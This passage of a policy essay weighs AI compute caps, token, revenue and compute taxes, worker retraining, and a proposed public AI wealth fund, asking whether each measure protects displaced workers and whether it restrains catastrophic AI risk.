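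Supporters can reply that construction jobs end when the building is finished, that some of the same people could build power lines or housing, and that the bill would require union jobs at any data centre built after the freeze. These are fair points, but an electrician with a mortgage may not be able to wait for Congress to meet the bill's conditions. Comparing the effects on builders and office workers would require estimating how many office jobs a given amount of compute replaces, and nobody has a good estimate. A government that froze construction would at least need to include builders among the people it compensated.

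### Doing more with the same chips

Better algorithms are a more basic problem for any compute limit, because they let a developer get the same results from fewer operations. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that improvements in algorithms from 2014 to 2023 did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, or about a threefold gain each year.

The effect on a cap can be large. Take the economy in which machines and people each had $10^{24}$ operations per second, and suppose the government freezes the machines at that level. If algorithms improve threefold a year across all kinds of work, then after two years a machine needs only a ninth as much compute to replicate a worker. The upper bound on labour's share falls from 50% to

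$$\frac{1/9}{1 + 1/9} = 10\%$$

After four years it is about 1%, the same as if the government had allowed a hundredfold increase in chips. If every kind of work became easier to automate at the same rate, long-run wages would stay level, because each unit of compute would produce more and its price would rise to match. But progress is rarely that even, and wages would fall for people whose work became easier to automate faster than average. Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each task eventually stops falling, which would end the process, but nobody knows how low that requirement will go.

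For safety rules, the same progress means that a fixed threshold covers fewer and fewer dangerous models. California's SB 53, a safety law passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that. Unless the law counts compute that Kaplan leaves out, those models fall outside its definition. A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but the rules would then cover more and more small developers, and the regulator would still have to rely on companies' own compute figures.

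A limit on the total stock of chips would hold up better than a threshold for single training runs, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Fewer data centres would mean fewer experiments, which would slow the algorithmic progress that would otherwise weaken the limit. The size of this effect is uncertain, since researchers short of chips would try harder to find methods that need less compute.

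Smith's example suggests that a cap on compute could also steer developers toward AI research. The doctor keeps a job because scarce compute goes to its most valuable use, and engineering is worth more than medicine. Under a cap, one of the most valuable uses would be having AI look for better algorithms. Restrepo similarly finds that an economy whose science lags behind its computing resources should at first put a larger share of compute into research. If developers did that, customers would get less AI and pay more for it, which would help office workers keep their jobs. But a larger share of the remaining compute would go to AI that helps build its successors, which is one of the uses safety researchers most want to slow down. The total amount of such research could still fall, because there would be less compute overall. To be sure that it did, a government would have to limit how developers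 use their chips as well as how many they have.

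## Can one tax support displaced workers and restrain dangerous AI?

A government could tax compute instead of capping it, or tax the AI that runs on it. The tax would discourage some uses of AI, and the revenue could support people who lose their work. But what the tax discourages depends on where the government applies it. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options that range from water fees for data centres to a surcharge on employers who displace workers. Three of them show the differences most clearly, and the first is a tax on tokens, the fragments of text or other data that a model reads and writes.

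| Tax on | Training a model | Developer's internal use | Customers' use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | No direct change | No direct change | Dearer |
| Training compute | Dearer | No direct change | No direct change for models that already exist |
| Company revenue from AI | No direct change | No direct change | Dearer, including subscriptions that don't charge by the token |

A broader compute tax, on running models as well as training them, would make all three activities dearer.

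Unlike the usual tax on profits, a tax on revenue would also apply to unprofitable companies. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, so they pay no federal corporate income tax. According to Osmonbekov, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a revenue tax of 3%, while conceding that it was not in his economic interest.

### Checking the token count

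Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that governments could enforce a token tax with tools that researchers have proposed for compute governance. Their tax is a percentage of the bill, so at 10%, a developer that charges $1 for tokens owes the government 10 cents. The bill is hard to check because the developer can see how its model produced an answer, but an inspector usually sees only the answer. The developer could under-report its tokens, or leave out the hidden ones that some models generate while working towards a reply.

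Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies check developers' token counts. These companies run models for developers and already record how much compute each developer uses and whether it goes to training or to running a model. The cloud company would first compare the developer's token count with its own logs. If it couldn't verify the count, it would charge a standard amount based on the average token count for that kind of model. Norway has used a similar method against tax evasion. If that failed too, auditors would get access to the developer's information about how the model generates its output. The cloud company would then tell the government how much tax is due.

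Irwin and colleagues admit that neither of the first two checks works reliably yet, so for now the government would have to rely on the most intrusive one. Some developers also own the data centres that run their models, so they would in effect be checking themselves. A firm that runs a freely available model on its own chips has no cloud company to check it. For those firms, Irwin and colleagues recommend research into an international register of advanced chips and into secure hardware that could confirm how a chip is being used.

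The records kept to administer the tax might do more for safety than the tax itself. A chip register, and logs that separate training from other work, would help a regulator find large training runs that developers had not declared. The government would have to give the safety regulator access to these records, since tax authorities normally keep such information confidential.

Irwin and colleagues also consider taxing compute directly. They accept that this may be easier to audit, but think compute is a worse measure of the work AI displaces. If a developer finds a way to generate the same website with half the operations, the compute tax on it halves, while they expect the token tax to stay the same. That is right for a fixed charge per token, but their own tax is a percentage of the price, so it would also fall if competition forced the developer to pass the saving on to customers. They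 would welcome combining the two taxes. They compare them only on economic grounds, however, and don't discuss whether taxing training would make AI safer.

Their exemption for businesses matters more for workers. They would tax only final consumers, following the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who argue in Brookings' *The future of tax policy* that taxing sales between businesses would make costs build up along the supply chain. An insurer that replaced its claims handlers with AI would therefore pay no tax on the AI it bought, while someone who asked a chatbot for help with a holiday would pay the tax. Taxing only consumers may be a sensible way to raise money, but it does little to discourage automation.

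### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

In August 2026, Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill that would tax AI sold to businesses too. The revenue would fund a Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, charities and others to create jobs in fields such as housing, child care and elder care. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) presents the tax as a way to save jobs as well, because it would help cancel the tax break companies get when they automate.

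A developer would pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever is higher. Casar said in an interview, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, that using two measures would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. The 2% and 3% rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less and increase as it rises above that. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, specifies U-4, an official unemployment rate that includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them.

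Casar said the tax would ramp up if AI caused significant job loss, but U-4 rises in any recession, whether or not AI caused it. U-4 could also stay low while firms hired fewer graduates, as American payroll data suggest they have been doing in the occupations most exposed to AI.

The available accounts of the bill differ on whether the token measure covers a developer's own use of its models, which matters for safety. Casar's office says it covers tokens that companies "sell", which would leave out internal use. PRIA says it covers tokens "processed", which could include internal use and perhaps even training data. The official long title, in U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), refers to "token usage", which could mean either. The revenue measure includes some transactions between related companies, so a developer could not avoid it simply by selling through an affiliate.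 But a company earns no revenue when its own staff use its model. PRIA also lists exclusions for some research, and a developer might argue that its experiments qualify.

Even the broader reading would tax internal use lightly. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of AI services. It owes $300 million under the revenue measure. The token measure comes to more than that only once the tokens are worth over

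$$\frac{3\%}{2\%} \times \$10 \text{ billion} = \$15 \text{ billion}$$

If the developer gives no tokens away to outsiders, it could use $5 billion worth itself before its tax bill rose. Each further dollar of internal use would add 2 cents to the bill.

According to Puresource News, Casar earlier proposed a broader tax that would have counted the computing power companies use to train and run models. The reported purpose was to stop companies from manipulating token counts, but the tax would also have made training more expensive.

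### From 3% to 900%

Suppose AI can do for $20 what a worker does for $200. If the developer passes on the whole of a 3% tax, the AI now costs $20.60, and the employer still saves $179.40 by using it. To make the two cost the same, the tax would have to be

$$\frac{200}{20} - 1 = 9 = 900\%$$

If AI's price then fell to $10, it would take a tax of 1,900%. A 3% tax could still change an employer's mind, but only if the AI cost between about $194 and $200. The tax break that Casar wants to cancel is much larger than the 3% tax. American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, which accounts for about $14 of the $200, while the AI tax adds 60 cents.

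The same 60 cents of tax also has to help the person who lost $200 of work. Replacing half the lost pay would take $100, which is a 500% tax on the $20 of AI that did the job. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (The American Prospect, 2026), Casar argued that AI could pay for a mass employment programme. If AI spending reaches $1.4 trillion next year, as one optimistic forecast predicts, a 3% tax on all of it would raise $42 billion. That would fund 560,000 jobs at the $75,000 Sperling proposes, under 3% of his 20 million. The bill's rates would rise if unemployment did, but they would have to rise far above 3% to fund the rest.

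A higher rate also shrinks the amount of AI that is left to tax. To see how, take 100 tasks that each cost $200 when a person does them, and suppose that AI's costs for them range evenly from zero to $200. With a tax rate of $t$, employers give AI the tasks it can do for less than $200/(1+t)$ before tax. The number of tasks AI does and the money the tax raises are

$$\text{tasks} = \frac{100}{1+t} \qquad \text{money} = \frac{\$10{,}000 \times t}{(1+t)^2}$$

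| Tax rate | Tasks AI does | Money raised | Money per task AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97 | $283 | $2.91 |
| 11.1% | 90 | $900 | $10 |
| 100% | 50 | $2,500 | $50 |
| 900% | 10 | $900 | $90 |

A tax of 11.1%, which leaves AI doing 90 of the tasks, raises the same amount as a tax of 900%, which leaves it doing 10. Revenue peaks at a rate of 100%, so a government that wants to slow automation further has to give up revenue. The figures depend on how AI's costs vary from task to task, but any tax high enough to prevent all automation would raise nothing.

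The conflict is less severe than it looks if the government supports only displaced workers. It then needs less money when AI displaces fewer of them, and the last column shows that a higher tax in this example always raises more for each task AI takes. The conflict is much worse if the tax has to pay for a basic income, because its cost doesn't fall when more people keep their jobs.

None of this makes 900% a good tax, because it would keep people doing $200 jobs that a machine could do for $20, and buyers would pay the higher price. The economic models that favour gradual automation give taxes of about 5–10%. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds that governments should even subsidise AI until office workers start thinking about switching to manual jobs.

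### Chips that earn nothing from customers

If a government taxes sales but not training or internal use, it gives developers a reason to do more of the activities that most worry safety researchers. Suppose customers will pay no more than $10, tax included, for what one chip produces in an hour. At a tax rate of $t$, the developer keeps

$$\frac{\$10}{1+t}$$

Suppose a customer pays $10, including tax, for an hour on a developer's chip. The developer does better to use the chip for its own research if that hour of research is worth more to it than what it keeps from the sale after tax. At a 3% tax, it keeps $9.71, so the tax affects only research that was already worth almost as much as a sale. At 100% it keeps $5, and at 900% only $1. A tax big enough to protect many jobs could therefore push a lot of computing into internal use, though the bill's opening rates are far too low to do that.

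A high tax would also cut developers' income, as slower deployment would, so they might have to buy fewer chips. Nobody appears to have tested which effect would be larger. Irwin and colleagues call for models of how much of the tax developers would pass on and how much economic activity would be lost, but not of how developers would use their chips. A direct test would compare the share of compute that developers devote to research before and after a tax. A government would need the logs of training and other work that Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to keep to make this comparison.

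Congress could reduce the problem by taxing internal use at the price a customer would pay, so that developers have no tax reason to favor their own research over sales. But it is hard to set a market price for a model that nobody outside the company can buy. A tax on the compute itself would not require one.

### A compute tax as a brake

Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, has called a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". Michel (2026) quotes the remark and disagrees with it in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. Johnson and Daron Acemoglu argue, in work summarised by Irwin and colleagues, that new technology brings broad prosperity only if it makes workers more productive and they have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. When power looms replaced hand-weavers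 in Britain, output rose but wages stagnated for decades. This argument suggests why slowing automation might appeal to Johnson, since it would give workers more time to organise and governments more time to respond.

Johnson's stated target is automation, but a tax on all compute would also reach training and internal use, which token taxes mostly miss. How much it would slow them depends on the rate. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget for training. A tax of $t$ cuts the compute it can buy by a factor of $1+t$. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as in the estimate that Thompson and colleagues cite, the developer makes up the loss in

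$$\frac{\ln(1+t)}{\ln 3} \text{ years}$$

A 10% tax would delay progress by about a month, a 100% tax by seven or eight months, and a 900% tax by just over two years. Each delay happens once, and progress then continues at its old speed. The delays would be longer if more expensive compute also slowed research into algorithms, and shorter if investors put in more money.

Legislators have proposed much lower rates than this for data centres. In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy describes a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge larger data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A 20-megawatt site that trained a model for seven months would use about 100 million kilowatt-hours and owe $1 million. If its 14,000 chips cost $2 an hour each to rent, the run would cost about $140 million, so the tax would add less than 1%. Salinas expects the tax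 to raise $1.76 billion a year for purposes such as affordable housing and hazardous waste cleanup. It is a reasonable way to make data centres contribute, but it is too small to make a developer cancel a frontier model.

A compute tax of any size also charges by the amount of computing, whatever its purpose. A developer would pay the same to train a weather model as to train one that could attack power grids, if both took the same number of operations. A rich company could also pay the tax and train the dangerous model anyway, which a binding limit would prevent. Congress could refund part of the tax for models that pass an outside safety assessment. That would give developers a financial reason to make their models pass, but it would improve safety only to the extent that the assessment can tell safe models from dangerous ones.

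### The case against taxing AI

The critics' most basic objection is that a tax would slow the productivity gains from AI. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (Ostertag 2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, notes that forecasters expect American productivity to grow by only 1.4% a year until 2035, whereas it often grew by more than 3% a year in the 1960s. The paper argues that more expensive AI would discourage smaller firms in particular from using it, and would raise costs in fields such as drug development and fraud detection. Michel adds that workers would bear much of the burden, because firms with fewer and worse tools pay less.

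These are good arguments against a 900% tax, but they are much weaker against a 3% tax, which would change hardly anyone's behavior and so would also do little to restrain dangerous AI. Michel's point also depends on AI continuing to help workers more than it replaces them. Even if it did, a compute tax that really lowered the risk of catastrophe might be worth slower productivity growth, but there is little sign that a tax at the rates now proposed would lower that risk.

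Ostertag also doubts that there is much of a problem to solve. She cites an ITIF estimate that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation, and calculates that labour's share of income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. That share has fallen by about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. But the 8% estimate dates from 2017, before any of today's models existed, and the slow historical decline is a poor guide to the effects of AI that could do most office work. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports a worst case from the Windfall Trust in which displacement cuts tax revenue in developed countries by 15%. A tax that grows with the use of AI is a fairly cheap precaution against that possibility, since it would take little from anyone if AI spread slowly.

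It is a weaker answer to Michel's complaint that the tax base is "too small and too elastic". He calculates that even a 100% tax on that $1.4 trillion of AI spending would not cover the federal deficit, and a rate that high would drive much of the spending away. He is right that an AI tax could not fund the government, but it could still fund a modest jobs programme, which is all that Casar's opening rates would allow.

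Both critics warn that AI companies would move abroad. The risk is smallest for a token tax based on the customer's location. If someone in Ohio pays for a personal chatbot that runs in a data centre in Brazil, Irwin and colleagues would still have the United States collect the tax, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its data centre. But American officials would need a way to make foreign sellers pay, or customers would switch to them. A tax on training is easier to avoid, because a developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another. Like a freeze on American data centres, a training tax could therefore push training out of American inspectors' reach.

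It is also hard to define what to tax. Senator Mark Kelly's rival bill would tax technology companies to pay for a labour-focused fund (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). The tax columnist Leahey (2026) points out that the bill taxes "computational processing" but defines the unit as 10 kilobytes of data. A three-megabyte photo would count as 300 units, while a short written request for a way to break into a bank's computers would fit within one. Taxing tokens raises a related problem, because different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and a sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another.

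A tax set as a percentage of revenue is easier to define, since companies already have to account for their sales, and it doesn't become far too high or low when the price of a token changes. It is probably the best of the three for a government that mainly wants money for displaced workers. Training and internal use bring in no sales, so a government that also wanted to limit them would have to meter the chips.

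## Do retraining and income support leave catastrophic risk unchanged?

A government could spend the revenue from an AI tax on a nursing course for a displaced claims handler, a monthly benefit or wage insurance. None of these would change the model that replaced the claims handler. Its developer would still train the next model at the same speed, and the developer's staff would still use both. Retraining and income support, however generous, therefore have no direct effect on catastrophic risk ($a_2 = 0$ in Tinbergen's algebra).

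Retraining and income support can still affect catastrophic risk through politics. Workers who retrain but find no job have more reason to demand limits on AI, while those who find good jobs may stop asking for limits. People who get an income from shares in AI companies may even want those companies to develop AI faster.

### Retraining after imports

The longest American record of retraining and income support comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress set up in 1962 for people who lost their jobs to imports and allowed to lapse in 2022. It paid for training and extended unemployment benefits. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft 2026) reviews six decades of evidence on the program, and much of the older evidence is discouraging. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed people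 who had not joined. After four years, the participants had almost caught up with the other group in employment and earnings, but they had not made up for the pay they missed while training. Mathematica estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained*, made a better comparison by using the fact that some Labor Department investigators approved far more applications than others. The department assigned each application to one investigator, so two groups of workers laid off from the same industry could have different chances of getting help for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Hyman followed about 300,000 displaced workers through census records. Those who retrained gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than comparable workers who did not retrain.

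Hyman's result deserves more weight than Mathematica's. People who chose to join TAA may have differed from other unemployed people in ways Mathematica could not observe, and the participants it studied finished training during a deep recession. Its four-year follow-up was also too short to capture most of the later gains. Even so, TAA was only a modest success. Hyman estimates its rate of return at between 0 and 9.1%, and by the tenth year participants were earning no more per year than non-participants. He attributes the fading of the gains mainly to skills going out of date.

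AI could make skills go out of date sooner. If the $50,000 is what remains after the $10,000 lost during training, the later gains come to about $60,000. If those gains faded twice as fast, they would halve to about $30,000, and the worker would end up only about $20,000 ahead.

Programmes that train people for particular industries have done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) re-examined four randomised trials with 6,465 participants. The programmes screened applicants, taught them skills wanted by local employers in fields such as health care, IT and manufacturing, and helped them find a job. In the year after training, people who had won a place earned 14–38% more than those who had not. Three of the trials followed people for five to eleven years, and the gains at the end were still 12–34%, mostly because participants had moved into better-paid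 work.

These participants were mostly low-income adults without degrees, and many were out of work when they started. The same course might do less for an experienced claims handler, whose previous salary would be harder to match. Choosing which industry to train people for is also riskier now. Year Up, the programme behind the 34% figure, prepares people aged 18 to 24 for entry-level jobs in IT, business and finance. Some of these are the kind of office jobs for which American firms seem to be hiring fewer young people.

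Some direct evidence on workers whose jobs AI can partly do comes from *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), which compared people who took federally funded training with similar people who received only help with job hunting. For those leaving occupations highly exposed to AI, training was worth about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 a quarter by 2022–2024. Trainees gained mainly by moving into less exposed work. People were not randomly assigned to training, so part of the difference may reflect who signs up, but it is hard to see why that alone would have tripled the gain.

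So retraining can work for many people, if there are jobs less exposed to AI for them to move into. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement* finds that 23.9 million of the 34.7 million American workers most exposed to AI have above-median capacity to adapt, based on characteristics that help people change jobs. The remaining workers, nearly 11 million, are less well placed to move.

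TAA's worst failure was that it reached too few workers. Leibenluft cites an estimate that imports from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Yet from 2004 to 2006 TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. In the programme's first six years or so, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received. Unions came to call it "burial insurance" and put their effort into resisting imports instead. An AI programme that reached as few people would probably leave most of the demand for restrictions in place.

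### Did help for workers reduce demands for tariffs?

Politicians have long hoped that compensation would make restrictions unnecessary. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) lists three goals of the programme, including to "bleed political pressure for protectionism". In 1976 American shoe manufacturers asked President Gerald Ford for barriers against imported footwear. Five of the six trade commissioners who examined the case recommended tariffs or quotas, but Ford refused and offered the industry's workers adjustment assistance instead.

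Kim and Pelc (2021), in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, tested whether this kind of substitution works. Using 25 years of data, they compared requests for trade protection from each American county with that county's record of TAA applications. After accounting for how hard imports had hit each county, they found fewer requests from those with a history of successful applications. The same was true for steel alone, an industry that often asks for duties on imports. According to Leibenluft, rejected applications had no such effect, though they should have had one if the pattern came merely from a habit of applying for government help.

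Leibenluft also summarises two election studies that point the same way. In 2004, voters punished the governing party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses, and the difference was larger where officials had refused more workers' applications for TAA. In 2016, Donald Trump did slightly worse in counties where officials had approved more applications. Approvals were not randomly distributed across counties, so other differences between counties might explain part of all three results. But together the results make it likely that compensation reduces the demand for protection, at least when workers receive it.

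Workers who want limits on AI would have their employers against them. Imported steel hurts an American steel company as well as its workers, so both may ask for tariffs. An insurer that replaces its claims handlers with AI benefits from doing so, and is unlikely to ask Congress for limits. The workers would have to ask by themselves, and they are spread across many industries and towns. Demand for restrictions might therefore start out weaker than demand for tariffs was, leaving less for compensation to reduce.

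The effect of compensation on catastrophic risk also depends on which restrictions it replaces. A claims handler who gets good wage insurance might stop demanding a law against automating claims. That would barely change catastrophic risk, because such a law would not have restricted AI development or internal use. The wage insurance itself also gives no reason to think an engineered pandemic is less likely.

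Compensating workers would weaken protection against catastrophe mainly where a measure that slows AI development depends on the votes of people worried about their jobs. A freeze on data centres might be such a measure, but few opponents of data centres mentioned jobs to Gallup, so most of the opposition would probably remain even if the government replaced every lost wage. A national pause on AI development might depend more on worried workers, and compensation could reduce their support, particularly if it kept them from organising at all.

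Surveys suggest that many people would support both kinds of measure. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, draws on research in which people facing technological change wanted to compensate those who lose from it, but also to slow it, regulate AI or protect existing work. Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner surveyed 1,035 Australians and found that those concerned about displacement backed a basic income, training and taxes on technology companies together.

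This doesn't contradict Kim and Pelc. A survey records what people say they would like, whereas petitions show what they made an effort to get, often after some of them had already received help. People may sincerely support both a benefit and a slowdown, then campaign less for the slowdown once they are receiving the benefit.

### Can secure people better afford a slowdown?

Income support could also make people more willing to accept restraint. A 2016 model by the economist Charles Jones suggests one reason. Clancy's *When technology goes bad* explains that, in this model, extra income adds less to people's lives the more they already have. If this effect is strong enough, people eventually become so well off that they would stop growth altogether rather than risk their lives for a little more.

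A small example shows how this could happen. Let $c$ be a person's income, with today's income equal to 1, and let $u(c)$ be how good their life is, with death counted as zero. They would accept a 10% rise in income that came with a probability $p$ of being killed if

$$(1-p)\,u(1.1c) > u(c)$$

Greater economic security can make people less willing to accept catastrophic risk from AI, but how much less depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Suppose AI would raise a person's income by 10% if it didn't kill them. Let their utility be $u(c) = 6 - 1/c$, where $c$ is income as a multiple of today's level, and let death have a utility of zero. They would accept a risk of death of up to 1.8% on today's income, but only 0.8% on twice that income. If extra income loses its value more slowly, as with $u(c) = 5 + \ln c$, doubling their income lowers the limit only from 1.9% to 1.6%.

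Jones's argument is about whole societies growing rich, and a benefit that replaces half of someone's lost pay does not make them rich. A more practical argument is that restraining AI also harms some people, and income support can compensate them. An electrician facing a freeze on data-centre construction would have much less reason to oppose it if the government covered their mortgage until they found other building work.

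Kennedy used the promise of adjustment assistance to win union backing for lower tariffs in the early 1960s. A government could use similar assistance to win backing for limits on AI, as long as it paid promptly. After their experience with Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), workers would have good reason to want the money before they gave their support.

Whether income support makes people more patient also depends on where the money comes from. An unemployment benefit funded from general taxes would pay the same amount during a pause, but a dividend from AI companies might not.

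### A dividend that falls when AI slows down

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales to give a public fund half their shares by issuing new ones. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 for the government. Existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company.

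The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations, according to Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill would allow Congress to spend 5% of its value each year, less running costs. If Congress shared all of that among 340 million people, each would receive about

$$\frac{5\% \times \$7 \text{ trillion}}{340 \text{ million}} \approx \$1{,}000$$

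If the government ordered a pause and investors cut their valuations of AI companies by 30%, the yearly payment would fall by about $300 per person, or $1,200 for a family of four. The full drop might be delayed, because the bill uses the average of the fund's month-end values over the year. A fall halfway through the year would reduce that year's payment by about $150 per person. Valuations might fall by less than 30% if a pause saved the companies a lot of money on training.

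A careful voter might think $300 a good price for a pause. American regulators often count the prevention of one death as worth more than $10 million. At $10 million, paying $300 makes sense if it lowers a person's chance of dying by at least

$$\frac{\$300}{\$10 \text{ million}} = 0.003\%$$

or 3 in 100,000. Many people who worry about catastrophe think a pause would do far better than that. But voters would see the smaller cheque, while nobody could show them the catastrophe that did not happen.

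The larger difficulty is that $1,000 is too little to live on. A claims handler who lost a $50,000 job would recover 2% of that pay. AI companies would have to grow enormously for the dividend to become a serious remedy for job loss. If the fund grew tenfold, each person would get $10,000 a year, and the same 30% fall would cost them $3,000. By then many recipients might have no wages to fall back on. The incentive to oppose a pause would therefore be strongest when AI had replaced the most work, which is probably also when models would be most dangerous.

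The bill does not guarantee anyone a cheque. Congress would have to approve the spending each year, and could use the money for health care, education or housing instead. That might make voters less likely to see their own income as tied to the value of AI companies, but a hospital that relied on the fund would still lose money in a pause.

### Votes on the board

Sanders has a strong reply to this worry, because his fund would hold voting shares as well as collect money. In the announcement he said Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public's half of the shares and choose as many directors as those votes allowed. The president would nominate its seven members and the Senate would confirm them. The directors' goals would include public safety and worker welfare. The bill would let them pursue these goals even against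 the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

This would give the public influence before a model is released, which most of the other measures do not. A director could ask what staff were doing with an unreleased model and raise objections. Half the votes would normally be enough to block a decision that needed a majority, but the commission would need at least one ally to pass a decision of its own. Managers do not usually ask shareholders to approve each training run, so the public's directors would first have to get such decisions brought before the board.

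One clause could make a joint pause very difficult. It bars the commission from using its votes in competing AI companies in any way that has the effect of coordinating how they compete. The commission could try to slow one developer whose model looked dangerous, but asking the leading developers to stop together would probably break the rule, since how fast they build stronger models is a large part of how they compete. Slowing only one would leave its rivals free to build something equally dangerous. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the clause, because all the public's directors would have the same goals. If Sanders wants the fund to slow AI development, an explicit exception for safety would be a simpler solution.

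The commission might not want to use the brake anyway. Its goals also include keeping the companies solvent, and its members would know that a lower share price meant less money for the public. A president who favoured faster AI development could nominate commissioners who agreed, but only from lists that congressional leaders supplied. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party.

The bill is unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists Sanders as its only sponsor. It would also face a court challenge. In the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) argue that taking half a company's shares would probably violate the constitutional ban on seizing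 private property without fair compensation.

### When the regulator is also a shareholder

A smaller public stake has more support in the industry. By July 2026, OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company and hoped that other developers would do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described the talks as very preliminary and reported that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. OpenAI presented the idea as a way for ordinary people to share in the gains from AI.

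At the time, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in that decision. Huddleston and DeHaven similarly warn that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the value of a company the government partly owns. The government already has an encouraging example in the chipmaker Intel, whose shares had risen by nearly 400% since the government took a 9.9% stake in August 2025.

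The direct financial incentive from a 5% stake would be fairly weak. If every company in Sanders's estimate gave up 5% instead of 50%, the fund would be worth $700 billion and pay each person about $100 a year. A 30% fall would cost them $30. An official is unlikely to approve a model they think could kill people just to avoid that loss. The stake could matter more in doubtful cases, where a company wants to release a model a few months earlier and nobody can prove that waiting would help. It could also bring the company's executives closer to the officials who regulate them, which may be worth more to OpenAI than 5% of its shares.

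*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* (Kalash, 2026) suggests keeping the owner and the regulator separate. A separate public fund would hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended, and the law would rule out special treatment on safety, liability or competition. Sanders's commission would instead use ownership to influence what companies build.

Kalash's design makes politicians less likely to misuse the shares, but also gives up the votes that might slow a dangerous project. Its value for safety would depend entirely on an independent regulator, which the United States does not yet have for frontier models. Until it does, a stake without votes would give the public a reason to want AI companies to grow but no new way to restrain them.

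### What Alaska and Norway did with their oil

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders cites Alaska and Norway, which both put oil money into public funds, as evidence that the public can share in a valuable resource. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend for decades, and Norway's fund is now worth more than $2 trillion. He does not discuss whether the money made people want to extract more oil, which is the question that matters for AI.

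Alaska's experience suggests that people can live with a payment that varies a lot. According to the bill's findings, the dividend fell 60%, from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023. But Alaskans did not have to choose between that money and a pause in drilling. The dividend's effect on support for drilling would also be hard to measure, because oil pays for public services and jobs in Alaska too, and residents might favour drilling for those reasons alone.

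Norway's fund invests abroad, in thousands of companies across many industries, so the return on money already in the fund depends very little on how fast Norway pumps oil. But new oil revenue still adds to the fund, which leaves some incentive to keep pumping. Sanders's fund would hold the AI companies' own shares, so its whole value would depend on investors' expectations for those companies.

An American fund could copy Norway by gradually selling its AI shares and buying a broad mix of others. The table compares this with the other designs, assuming that AI companies eventually make up a tenth of the mixed fund and that other shares don't change in price.

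| Public stake | Yearly payment per person | Cost per person if AI shares fall 30% | Votes that could slow a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of AI companies | $1,000 | $300 | Half |
| 5% of the same companies, without votes | $100 | $30 | None |
| $7 trillion in a broad mix of shares | $1,000 | $30 | Very few |

If the government sold its AI shares, the public would lose most of its reason to oppose a pause, but the government would lose nearly all its shareholder votes. It could keep those votes without turning the public against a pause by holding the shares and promising everyone a fixed $1,000 a year. If a pause then cut the fund's yearly payout by 30%, Congress would have to raise about $105 billion from other taxes. People with high incomes could pay most of that, and someone who had lost their job to AI would still get the full $1,000.

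## Do rules that keep people in the work also keep AI under control?

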